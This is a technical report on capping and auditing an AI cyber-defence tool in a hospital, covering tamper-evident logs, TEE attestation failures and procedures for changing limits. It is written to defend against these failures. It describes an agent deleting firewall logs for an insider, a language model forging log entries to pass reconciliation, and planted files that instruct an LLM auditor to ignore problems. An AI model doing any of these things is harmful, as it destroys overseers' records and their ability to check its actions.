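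In the toy hash chain above, the genuine four-entry log ended at 61, and a version with a false second entry ended at 10. If a dishonest ledger operator shows the genuine log to the insurer and the false one to a regulator, the two readers can detect the deception by comparing digests, because they hold different values for a four-entry log.

The readers may have checked the log at different times. If the insurer checked after three entries, it holds the value 63, which it can't compare directly with the regulator's 10. The insurer can ask the ledger for proof that the regulator's four-entry log begins with the three entries the insurer saw. The regulator's version had the value 70 after three entries, so the ledger cannot produce a valid proof.

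In Birkholz and colleagues' design, the ledger signs a receipt for each entry, and anyone can check the receipt offline. Two conflicting receipts are therefore evidence against the ledger's operator that is hard to deny. But readers will only find the conflict if they compare receipts, and readers such as an insurer and a regulator may never be in contact.

Digests can be compared by witnesses, outside parties that sign a ledger's latest digest only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are w witnesses, and readers accept a digest only if k of them have signed it. To get two conflicting digests accepted, the ledger needs k signatures on each, so at least 2k − w witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, and the ledger could still operate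 with one witness offline. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough.

Witnesses see only digests, so they learn nothing about the hospital's incidents. For the same reason, they can't tell whether an entry is true.

### When the network fails

If the hospital loses its internet connection at 14:00 and regains it at 16:00, the next anchor proves that the entries from those two hours existed by 16:00, but someone could still have rewritten them at 15:30. During the outage, the log is only as independent as whoever holds it inside the building, and a dishonest administrator could disconnect the hospital to gain time for rewriting entries.

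If the enforcer normally anchors at fixed intervals, the insurer can at least see the gap. Signed reports on the sensors also help, because an intruder would have to alter those too.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests how to treat such a gap. In its invented example, a firm loses an hour of approval records while moving its storage. The auditor judges the affected action "undecidable", without concluding that anyone broke the rules, and reports the loss as a separate failing. The insurer could treat entries that the hospital may have rewritten in the same way.

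### Twenty isolations or twenty-three

The best test of completeness is to compare two records with different writers. Suppose the enforcer recorded 20 isolations between ten and eleven o'clock, and the machines reported 23. The hospital should compare individual entries as well as totals, because a missing entry and a missing report cancel out in the totals. It finds that 19 entries match reports, leaving one entry without a report and four reports without an entry.

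| Machine | What the records show | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The enforcer sent a command, but no report came back | The machine was switched off, or its sensor is lying |
| 88 | A technician's account isolated it | The technician did it, or someone stole the password |
| 140 | The sensor obeyed an unsigned command | The sensor still accepts an old type of command |
| 205 | The command has a valid signature but an unknown serial number | A second copy of the enforcer is running, or someone deleted an entry |
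| 260 | It reported two isolations with one serial number | Someone resent an old command, and the sensor failed to reject it |

The totals differ by only three, but there are five discrepancies, and they have different consequences. If the technician did isolate machine 88, that did not breach the ceiling, which applies only to the tool. If the tool sent the unsigned command to machine 140, it issued 21 commands in an hour and exceeded its ceiling, even though the enforcer made no mistake. Fixing that would mean closing the route the command took, since improving the enforcer would not help.

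The hospital may be unable to tell which explanation is right. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The tool should therefore have an account that no person uses.

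Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. They kept a separate record of all messages to and from the model, and of the programs each agent started. In one test, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about additions or changes in 84 clean records. They then gave the rules to a language model and asked it to insert false entries. It succeeded by copying genuine entries, which passed all 35 times. The researchers stopped this by allowing each outside record to match only once. The hospital needs the same rule, or the repeated command to machine 260 would look like a match.

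Comparing the two records can disprove a claim more easily than it can prove one. One authenticated extra command from the tool shows that it exceeded its limit. If both records show 20 isolations, the hospital still has to establish that the machines would have reported every isolation. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each record state what it covers. If only 4,900 of 5,000 sensors responded, the hospital knows about only those 4,900 machines, so a count of 23 isolations is a minimum.

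A compromised sensor can also leave its own isolation out of the record. The hospital's network switches could provide a third record, since they can detect when a machine stops communicating.

### Auditors that read everything and reveal little

The hospital may have good reasons not to show its insurer the full log, which describes its network, its weaknesses and its staff. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes an auditor that both sides can trust, a language-model agent running inside a TEE. Applied to the hospital, it would work like this:

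1. The hospital gives the auditor a signed list with a hash of every file open to inspection. If a file changes later, the audit stops.
2. The insurer checks an attestation that the approved auditor program is running.
3. The insurer asks a question, such as whether a person approved every change to the protected list in March.
4. The auditor searches the files. It and the hospital both sign a running hash of everything they exchange.
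5. The insurer receives one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. It gets no explanation.

Each answer carries at most two bits, since log₂ 4 = 2. A session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit key. Four sessions could in principle reveal the whole key, so the hospital should limit the total across sessions, as it does for isolations.

Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 published research papers, and each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When the system compared each codebase with a different paper chosen at random, it correctly found every time that the code didn't implement the paper. However, the TEE was only emulated in software, and the auditor relied on a remote Gemini model whose provider could see the data. A small model inside the TEE would avoid that exposure but reason less well.

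A dishonest hospital could plant a file that tells the auditor to ignore problems. Rowstron accepts that this might work, but the hospital would have signed a list containing the file, and that list could be used against it in a later dispute.

The auditor also receives only what the hospital supplies. If the log omits three isolations, the auditor's answer may be wrong even if the auditor works correctly. The insurer should require that the log match its outside anchor and that the auditor also receive the sensors' reports. For a question that only requires counting, a short fixed program in the TEE would be better than a language model, because hidden instructions can't change how it counts.

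### Duties to delete

Independent copies make personal data harder to delete. Even after the hospital erases an entry's contents, an outside ledger may keep its digest forever. If the digest covers only a username, anyone with the staff list can hash each name until one matches. The enforcer should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and the hospital should destroy that value along with the contents.

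*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim. To reconcile isolations, the hospital needs a serial number, a machine, a time and the type of account that gave the command, but rarely anyone's name. The hospital should finish its checks before erasing an entry's contents, because nobody can reconcile the entry afterward.

### What the rules require

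AU-9, one of two relevant controls in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, covers the protection of logs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites it as a direct source on preventing unauthorised changes and deletions. Access controls alone can satisfy the basic version of AU-9. NIST adds cryptographic protection and storage on a physically separate system only in its baseline for high-impact systems.

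AU-10, also only in that baseline, requires evidence that a particular person, or a process acting for one, performed an action. The enforcer's signature shows that the enforcer approved a command. To show that the tool requested it, the tool would have to sign its requests with its own key.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. None of these articles requires tamper evidence or an outside copy, so a log kept in an ordinary text file could comply.

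These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

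Many security tools will probably never be covered, because although Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, a recital of the original Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Technical standards may eventually require more than the Act does. As of September 2026, a European standard on AI logging was awaiting approval and an international one had reached its final draft.

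Government guidance focuses on preventing agents from altering their logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, that a person review any request to delete them, and that several independent monitors compare agents' reports with system logs. These measures would help keep records complete and true, but they don't provide a way to detect later tampering by an administrator.

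The guidance also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, and disconnecting hospital computers is not low-risk. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive about agents in cyber defence, but it also asked for explicit limits on what they do alone and for actions that people can audit and, where necessary, reverse.

The IETF's work comes closest to requiring independent records. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues is now a Proposed Standard, an early but official stage. They designed it for statements about software, such as test results, but an enforcer could register its log entries in much the same way. The entries can be encrypted, so the ledger's operator does not need to see their contents.

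A separate IETF draft on agent identity, called AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the draft's security sections were unfinished. An IETF working group has since taken it on, but it remains a draft and creates no legal duty. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the draft's minimum fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet that minimum by recording 20 isolations without naming the machines, and nobody could match those entries against the sensors' reports.

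## How trusted hardware fails

An insurer that doesn't trust the example hospital can still trust an attestation, provided the hardware that signed it works. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke three of the four leading designs for protected execution, some of them several times.

Most of these attacks require something a hijacked tool doesn't have. A state could probably exploit any of the failures below, so the last column lists who else is best placed to exploit each one.

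| Failure | What an attacker needs | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the enforcer's own code | A way to send it requests | The tool itself |
| Flaw in firmware or the processor | Usually control of the host's hypervisor | A remote intruder on the host, or its owner |
| Leakage through shared processor resources | Software on the same processor, usually with control of the host | The same people |
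| Physical access | A few minutes at the server | The owner or a technician |
| Stolen or misissued attestation key | One key that the checker accepts | The owner |
| Bad chip or update | The maker's signing key, or a place in its supply chain | Few besides a state, though makers also make mistakes |
| Misconfiguration | A setting that somebody left open | The tool or a remote intruder |

### What a hijacked tool can reach

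The tool can always send requests to its enforcer, so it can always look for bugs there. Special hardware does nothing to prevent this.

A tool can also exploit weaknesses in the hardware it shares with other programs. In September 2025, SecurityWeek reported on Phoenix, an attack that gained full control of computers with DDR5, the current type of server memory, in under two minutes. Phoenix took over the operating system rather than a TEE, but a limit that relied on that operating system would have failed.

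Breaking a TEE usually requires control of the hypervisor, which a tool inside a virtual machine doesn't normally have. But the hospital could give it that control by accident, because security tools often have administrator rights on servers. If one of those servers hosts the enforcer, anyone who hijacks the tool also gains control of the host. The hospital should deny the tool access to that server.

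Leakage is a smaller problem for an enforcer than for most protected programs. Programs on the same processor share parts of it, and one can sometimes work out what another is doing. *TDXRay* (2026) recovered the questions that people had typed to an AI model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, and *SKYFALL* read data from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Both attacks need a privileged position on the host. The enforcer only needs to keep its keys secret, since the number of machines the hospital has isolated today is hardly sensitive. Anyone who stole a signing key could sign any number of commands, which is a good reason to keep the key in a device that doesn't share a processor with anything else.

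### When the host is hostile

A confidential virtual machine exists mainly to protect its contents from the host, so a successful attack by the host is a failure by the vendor's own standard. AMD's SEV-SNP had several such failures in 2026.

*StackWarp* (2026) let someone who controlled the host run code inside a protected virtual machine on five generations of AMD processors. AMD released fixes in July and October 2025, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that those for some embedded chips were not due until April 2026.

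*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, without physical access to the machine. AMD's threat model, its statement of which attackers the product should stop, treats both components as untrusted. *BREAKFAST* (2026) argued that the weakness was systemic, and *Mior* (2026) later achieved the same results by a different method.

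If the hospital ran its enforcer on a rented AMD server, a cloud company using one of these attacks could reset the count and still send the insurer a valid report. Keeping up with fixes would also be hard. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, one AMD firmware fix for Mior was dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the rest in December, about a month after the attack was widely publicized. Server owners then have to wait for the server maker's update.

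Arm CCA, the design that Airlock uses, has no comparable record of failures. This is weak evidence that it is safer, because researchers have had few processors to attack.

### A few minutes with the server

Three attacks published in October 2025 used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory, and a fourth followed in September 2026. The attacker also needs control of the operating system or hypervisor, which the server's operator already has.

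| Attack | Products | Rough cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | $50 | The ability to read and change memory protected by SGX, and to break SEV-SNP's protection |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
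| DDRop | The same three, with DDR5 | $159 | Control of protected memory on TDX, and forged TDX attestation |

Physical attacks on trusted hardware have proved surprisingly cheap, and they can be quick. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment to observe a server's memory, but built theirs from second-hand parts. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the Battering RAM device, put its cost below 50 euros. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relayed an estimate that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes.

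*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the result that bears most directly on a ceiling: a device that made a server keep using old data as if it were current. The memory encryption in all three products can hide data but cannot confirm that it is the latest version. A running enforcer could therefore, in principle, keep reading a total of three isolations after the tool had made 20. The researchers did not try this on a counter, but they did make an untrusted virtual machine on Intel TDX pass attestation as a trusted one.

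Intel and AMD told researchers that attacks of this kind were outside their threat models. Intel (2025) declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because its memory encryption was never meant to fully protect against someone with physical access. An optional mode on newer processors gives more protection against Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge attestation in that mode too. After TEE.fail, Intel kept its position (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD announced that it would not release a fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

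AMD's exclusions cover some software attacks as well. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the leakage techniques in that research as known, documented and out of scope.

The vendors' position makes sense for a customer who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings, but much less for one who bought the product to avoid trusting the operator.

### The tool and its operator are different adversaries

A software agent cannot open a server's case itself. It might persuade a technician to do so, but that is an indirect way to isolate a few more machines. The physical attacks are therefore little evidence of whether a hijacked tool can exceed its ceiling. Hardware limits still look harder for such a tool to cross than software limits, as long as it cannot administer the host.

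The hospital, however, can open its own servers. Suppose its staff secretly raised the approved limit of 20 machines an hour, and the tool then isolated 60 in one hour. If the insurer will pay only if the approved limit was in force, the hospital could use a forged attestation to show that it was. The parts for DDRop would cost almost nothing compared with the insurance payout, and the researchers have published the designs and software. The hospital would still need someone skilled enough to use them and willing to commit fraud.

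De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get access: rogue technicians and contractors, anyone who handles the server during delivery, and law enforcement agencies that can compel an operator to cooperate. A ship or a remote power station has fewer guards than a data centre, so the enforcer is more exposed to physical attack where owners most need it on site.

In the earlier calculation, the ceiling's probability of failure was at most a × e + d. Physical attacks raise d, the chance that someone breaks the enforcer without going through the tool. They barely change e, the chance that whoever subverts the tool also subverts the enforcer.

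### One stolen key, many false reports

Some failures spread well beyond the machine where they happen. Chuang and colleagues could use the Intel key they extracted to sign reports for software that ran with no protection. They also passed the check for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to offer SEV-SNP, using only software. AMD derives a separate attestation key from this secret for each firmware version, so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware cannot pass as an updated one. Anyone with the root secret can produce a valid attestation report for every version. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack relied on a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw is in code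 built permanently into the chip, so an insurer would be wise to reject all reports from that generation.

A small calculation shows why the list of accepted machines matters. Let p be the probability that someone has stolen a usable key from any one machine, and let the insurer accept keys from N machines. If the thefts are independent, the probability that at least one stolen key would pass is:

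1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in 100,000. If the insurer accepts any genuine processor from a maker with a million in use, the probability is about 99.995%. If it accepts only the hospital's three servers, the probability is about 0.003%. These numbers are invented, but the difference is so large that the exact value of p hardly matters. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to accept only listed processors or to check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility.

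Even if the list is short, the hospital could still extract the key from its own listed server. To prevent that, someone else must have physical custody of the machine.

Attestation can also fail even when every key is safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products included the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

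### Chips and updates from the maker

A TEE's owner also has to trust how its maker builds and updates it. Though generally favourable to the technology, *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that TDX depends on Intel's supply chain and firmware, while SEV-SNP depends on AMD's security processor and key distribution system. A state that could force a maker to sign a malicious update might defeat every enforcer on that maker's chips, and the hospital would have almost no way to detect it.

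No public evidence points to a deliberate backdoor in these cases, but updates have removed protection without one. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that an AMD firmware update had silently turned off memory encryption on some consumer processors. AMD wouldn't explain why. Four days later, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reported that the company would restore it in July after complaints. The feature was simpler than SEV-SNP, and business versions of the chips kept it, but affected owners who had checked their settings at purchase still lost a protection without doing anything.

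Outsiders can sometimes use the update channel too. Shen and Qin cite EntrySign, a 2025 attack that let people load processor updates AMD had never approved.

### TRITON

The best-known attack on a separate protective device did not require access to its circuits. In 2017, intruders broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers work separately from the plant's ordinary control system and shut the process down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, whatever the ordinary system is doing.

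The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant team investigated, published its account that December. The intruders had taken over a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and tried to change the controllers' behaviour with malware called TRITON. Each controller had a physical key switch that determined whether it would accept new programs, but somebody had left the switch in the program position.

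The attempt failed by chance when some controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, which led to the investigation. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

The malware also exploited a flaw in the controllers' firmware, but locking the controllers with the key switch would probably have kept the intruders from loading their program. The plant had bought separate, purpose-built hardware with a physical lock, and lost most of the benefit because the controllers were unlocked and reachable over the network.

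Similar gaps are common in computers. Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers leave AMD's hardware check on start-up firmware unconfigured. The hospital's enforcer will need a way to accept a corrected program. The safest is a physical switch that staff turn only for maintenance, with an alarm if it stays on. The sensors could also reject commands while the switch is on.

### What survives each failure

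| Failure | Ceiling | Earlier records | Later records | Outside trust in attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the enforcer's code | Lost, if the flaw affects the limit | Safe once anchored | Doubtful | Reports are accurate, but describe a faulty program |
| Flaw in firmware or the processor | Lost on that machine | Safe once anchored | Lost on that machine | Lost until a repair, if there is one |
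| Leakage | Holds unless the command-signing key leaks | Unchanged, but perhaps no longer secret | Open to forgery if the log's key leaks | Holds unless the attestation key leaks |
| Physical access | Lost on that machine | Safe once anchored | Lost on that machine | Lost, perhaps for other machines too |
| Stolen attestation key | Holds on the genuine enforcer | Safe once anchored | A fake enforcer's records may look genuine | Lost wherever the checker accepts that key |
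| Bad chip or update | Possibly lost on all of that maker's machines | Safe from later changes, but perhaps false from the start | Doubtful on all of them | Lost for that maker |
| Misconfiguration | Too high, or easy to bypass | Safe once anchored | Genuine but perhaps incomplete | Holds only for the settings it measures |

Anchored records hold up best when the hardware fails, because the evidence is already on somebody else's computer. That computer should not depend on the same product. Nimble, for example, keeps its counts on helpers that run in TEEs, so a flaw in one maker's design could defeat the enforcer and a majority of the helpers at once. An owner could avoid this by choosing helpers whose TEEs come from several makers.

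Later records still have some value in the rows marked "lost" or "doubtful", because the hospital's sensors write their own reports, and an intruder who controls only the enforcer cannot change those.

### Repairs that take years

Companies can often fix software bugs in days, but hardware repairs are slower and sometimes impossible. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, November 2026) describes flaws that cut the time needed to guess a six-digit disk password from 19 years to 20 days. Computers with the affected Winbond memory chips need new hardware.

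Older equipment may never get a fix. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that the company has left unrepaired because the affected processors no longer receive security support. AMD adds that an attacker would already need administrator rights. This limits the danger for most customers, but much less for owners of security tools, because those tools often have such rights.

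Redesigning the chips takes even longer. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) studied how to build enforceable limits into the chips that train advanced AI. They estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old, counting from when a maker starts work. AI companies replace their chips quickly, so a hospital would probably take longer.

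Only a few companies make server processors with these protections, which makes switching difficult. A hospital that abandoned AMD after Mior might well choose Intel, but the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks broke Intel's TDX.

### Limiting the cost of a failure

Small, verified code is the best defense against flaws in the enforcer itself. It doesn't help when the hardware beneath it fails, because a proof about a program holds only if the processor runs it correctly. DDRop, for example, worked without any bug in the virtual machine it attacked.

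Using different vendors for the enforcer and the log makes one flaw less likely to defeat both. This preserves evidence of a breach but does not prevent one. To protect the ceiling as well, the hospital could run two enforcers on different makers' hardware and have the sensors require both signatures. If each had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But the tool would stop whenever either enforcer was unavailable, which would be about 2% of the time if each were down 1% of the time. For the hospital, the extra protection probably doesn't justify maintaining a second system, though it might for a power grid.

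Physical protection deals with the attacks that vendors exclude. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a tamper-evident case, which shows that someone has opened it, from a tamper-responsive one, which disables the device before an intruder can extract its keys. They consider a tamper-evident case sufficient for checking what a device has done, but say that a promise about what it will do needs a tamper-responsive one. An insurer that wants reliable records could therefore put numbered seals on the hospital's server and inspect them each year. An enforcer on a ship has to keep its limit even if an enemy captures the enforcer, so it needs a device that destroys its own keys. Chipmakers are starting to offer more physical protection, and Amir (2026) reports one example in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

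## Reaching and raising the ceiling

Even if the hardware never fails, the example hospital's tool may reach its limit of 20 isolations an hour while ransomware is still spreading. The hospital has to decide in advance what happens then and who may change the limit.

### What happens at the limit

The enforcer can respond in one of these ways:

- Stop: it refuses further isolations until the budget renews. The tool can still raise alerts.
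- Continue: it allows the isolation and sounds an alarm.
- Hand over: it holds the isolation and asks a person.

If a tool may continue past the ceiling, the ceiling is only a warning, which a hijacked tool would ignore. Continuing makes sense only below a second, higher limit at which the tool has to stop. Handing over to a person needs a fallback, either stopping or continuing, in case nobody answers. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system that asks for a person's approval before an agent uses certain signing keys and treats silence as a refusal.

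Official standards let the owner choose how a system responds to failure. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces a NIST control that allows the system to do nothing, shut down processes or contact designated staff. The best choice depends mostly on which mistake people could undo.

| Situation | If the tool wrongly acts | If the tool wrongly waits | Sensible default |
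|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on office laptops | Staff reconnect the laptops | Files may be lost for good | Continue, up to a second limit |
| Wiping a suspect server, if the hospital allowed it | Data may be lost for good | Staff can isolate the server and wipe it later | Stop |
| Possible intrusion on a ward's drug-record computers | A patient may get the wrong dose | A patient may get the wrong dose | Hand over |

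A power grid needs similar distinctions. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe a substation where a tool may have only milliseconds to cut off part of the network. They would let the tool do this automatically but forbid it to alter the relays that protect the equipment, except under emergency authority.

Reaching the limit is evidence that something unusual is happening. The cause could be a very large attack or a broken or hijacked tool, and these call for opposite responses. A request for a person to raise the limit should therefore include sensor reports as well as the tool's own account.

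### An infection that doubles every ten minutes

Suppose one machine is infected at ten o'clock and the number doubles every ten minutes. There are 2 infected machines at 10:10, 4 at 10:20, and 64 at 11:00. If the tool detects the infection only at 11:00, it isolates 20 and leaves 44 connected. An hour later, when the budget renews, those 44 have become about 2,800.

This model assumes that the tool recognises every infected machine, never isolates a healthy one, and isolates machines instantly. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt and that there are always more machines to infect. In a network of 5,000, growth would slow as the infection ran out of targets.

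Under these assumptions, a limit of B isolations is enough if detection takes at most 10 × log₂(B) minutes. For a limit of 20, that is about 43 minutes. Doubling the limit to 40 allows only ten more minutes, so faster detection may help more than a higher limit.

Detection also has to be thorough. Suppose the tool starts at 10:40, when 16 machines are infected, but finds only half of them each time it looks. It isolates 8, the other 8 double to 16 by 10:50, and it isolates 8 more. At 11:00 it has only 4 isolations left.

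The hospital could change its rule in several ways. The table shows how each would work if the tool noticed the infection at 11:00.

| Rule | Infected machines still connected | Most a hijacked tool could isolate in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 20 | 44, and about 2,800 an hour later | 20 |
| Raise the limit to 100 | None | 100 |
| Allow 80 extra half-hour isolations, for office laptops only | None, if at least 44 of the 64 are office laptops | 100, but 80 of them for only half an hour |
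| Ask a person after 20, who approves the rest in ten minutes | 88 until the approval, then none | 20, plus whatever the person approves |

A limit of 100 stops the infection but lets a hijacked tool do five times as much damage. Raising the limit only for actions that staff can easily reverse seems better for the hospital, since a laptop that is offline for half an hour is usually just a nuisance. Someone would have to renew the isolation before it expired, or the infected laptops would reconnect. But that person would have 30 minutes to decide while the infection was contained, whereas under the last rule the infection keeps growing until they answer.

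Waiting for human approval can also use up the daily limit. After a ten-minute wait, the tool would need 108 isolations in total, but the hospital allows 100 a day, so the approver would have to raise both limits.

Ten minutes is only an example. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* reports CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from one machine to another. Cybercriminals averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If an infection could keep doubling every 27 seconds, it would reach 64 machines in under three minutes, too fast for any approver to keep up.

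### Using up the budget on purpose

Tools can exceed their budgets without an attacker's help. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested defensive agents in a simulated company network with a budget of 50 machine restores per episode. A restore removes an intruder but takes the machine offline. Agents trained only to defend the network averaged 311 to 430 restores per episode. When Silva added the budget to the training of one type of agent, its average fell from 355 to 15.5, and it exceeded the budget in 0.3% of episodes. Such training would complement an enforcer, because a tool that has learned to use fewer restores should reach its limit less often.

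Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. Their rule-based agent stopped the attacks, but at a high cost, because it acted against every alert. An attacker who could trigger false alerts could make such an agent use up its whole budget.

Suppose an attacker causes false alarms on 20 of the hospital's machines at 10:00, and the tool isolates all of them. The attacker then infects a real target at 10:05. The tool can't isolate anything until 11:00. By then the infection has been doubling for 55 minutes and has reached about 45 machines, but the renewed budget covers only 20. With a full budget, the tool could have stopped this infection at any time in its first 43 minutes.

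The hospital could reserve some isolations, for example five of the 20 for servers, so that false alarms on laptops couldn't use them all up. The enforcer can check this rule against a list of servers, whereas a reserve for "serious" alerts would depend on the tool's own judgement. The attacker can still trigger false alarms on servers. The reserve also leaves only 15 isolations for laptops, so if an infection spreads only among laptops, the time available to detect it falls from 43 minutes to 39.

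Separate budgets for each part of the network would stop false alarms in the offices from disarming the tool in the operating theatres. But an attacker can cause false alarms in the part they plan to attack, where the budget is now smaller.

Another option is to return an isolation to the budget when staff reconnect a machine. If they recognised the 20 false alarms by 10:15, the tool would have its full budget back while only two machines were infected. However, the limit would then apply to the number of machines offline at once, not the number of isolations in an hour. If the tool could reconnect machines itself, a hijacked tool could isolate 20, release them a minute later and isolate 20 others, interrupting up to 1,200 machines an hour. The enforcer should return budget only when a person confirms the reconnection, and only a set number of times a day, because an intruder may have stolen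 that person's password.

An alarm after the tenth isolation costs almost nothing. It gives staff a chance to recognise a trick before the budget runs out.

### Changing the ceiling

Someone who can raise the limit from 20 to 5,000 has more power over the hospital's network than the tool does. The procedure for changing the ceiling therefore needs at least as much protection as the enforcer. A temporary increase could work like this:

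1. A member of the security team writes a new ceiling file. It raises the hourly limit to 120 and the daily limit to 150, for office laptops only, and contains a reason, a version number (8) and an expiry time two hours away.
2. Each key holder reads the change on a separate device, which displays it directly from the file.
3. Three of the five key holders sign the file's hash.
4. The enforcer checks that the signatures are valid and come from three different people, that the file has not expired, and that 8 is higher than any version it has accepted before.
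5. The enforcer records the old limits, the new limits and the signers, and anchors the record. The new limits then take effect. The 20 isolations already made still count, so the tool has 100 left this hour.
6. After two hours the standing limits return. Another increase needs version 9 and new signatures.

Without the version number, an intruder could reuse a genuine file from an earlier emergency if the file had not yet expired. The enforcer has to store the latest version number as carefully as it stores its count.

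In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the rule in step 2 to single actions as well. They say the approver's screen should show the action itself, not the agent's description of it.

If the hospital has sealed the enforcer's command-signing key to one exact ceiling file, every approved change to that file will lock the key at the next restart. The hospital could instead seal the key to the enforcer's program and the key holders' public keys, and have the enforcer check the key holders' signatures on each ceiling file.

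Lowering the limit should take only one signature, so anyone who suspects the tool can restrain it quickly. An intruder with a stolen key could abuse this by setting the limit to zero before an attack. A single-signature reduction should therefore alert the other key holders and expire within an hour unless a second person confirms it.

### How many people should have to agree

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to deceive enough key holders, but also harder to reach enough of them at night. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of five key holders independently has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes and a 10% chance of signing a fraudulent request that reaches them.

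| Signatures needed | Chance that enough people answer in time | Chance that a fraudulent request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 41% |
| 2 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.9% |

Real key holders are not independent. One convincing message that seems to come from the chief executive might deceive all five, so they should come from different departments and check the request with each other by phone. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when public safety depends on an immediate response.

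Coercion is harder to prevent. Each key holder could have a second PIN that appears to approve the request but produces an invalid signature and alerts security. A threatened key holder could then appear to comply without raising the limit, as long as the attacker doesn't know about the second PIN.

Keys also get lost. If raising the limit requires signatures from three of five keys and three are lost, nobody can raise it, though the tool still works under the current limit. The hospital could keep a spare key in a safe, but it shouldn't let the tool's vendor keep a master key that can replace the others, because whoever controlled that key would control the ceiling. Replacing a key holder should require at least as many signatures as raising the limit.

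### Emergency override

The hospital may want one person to be able to act alone when getting three signatures would take too long. NIST's catalogue allows an audited override when human life or an organisation's critical functions are threatened, with the conditions and the people who may use it defined in advance.

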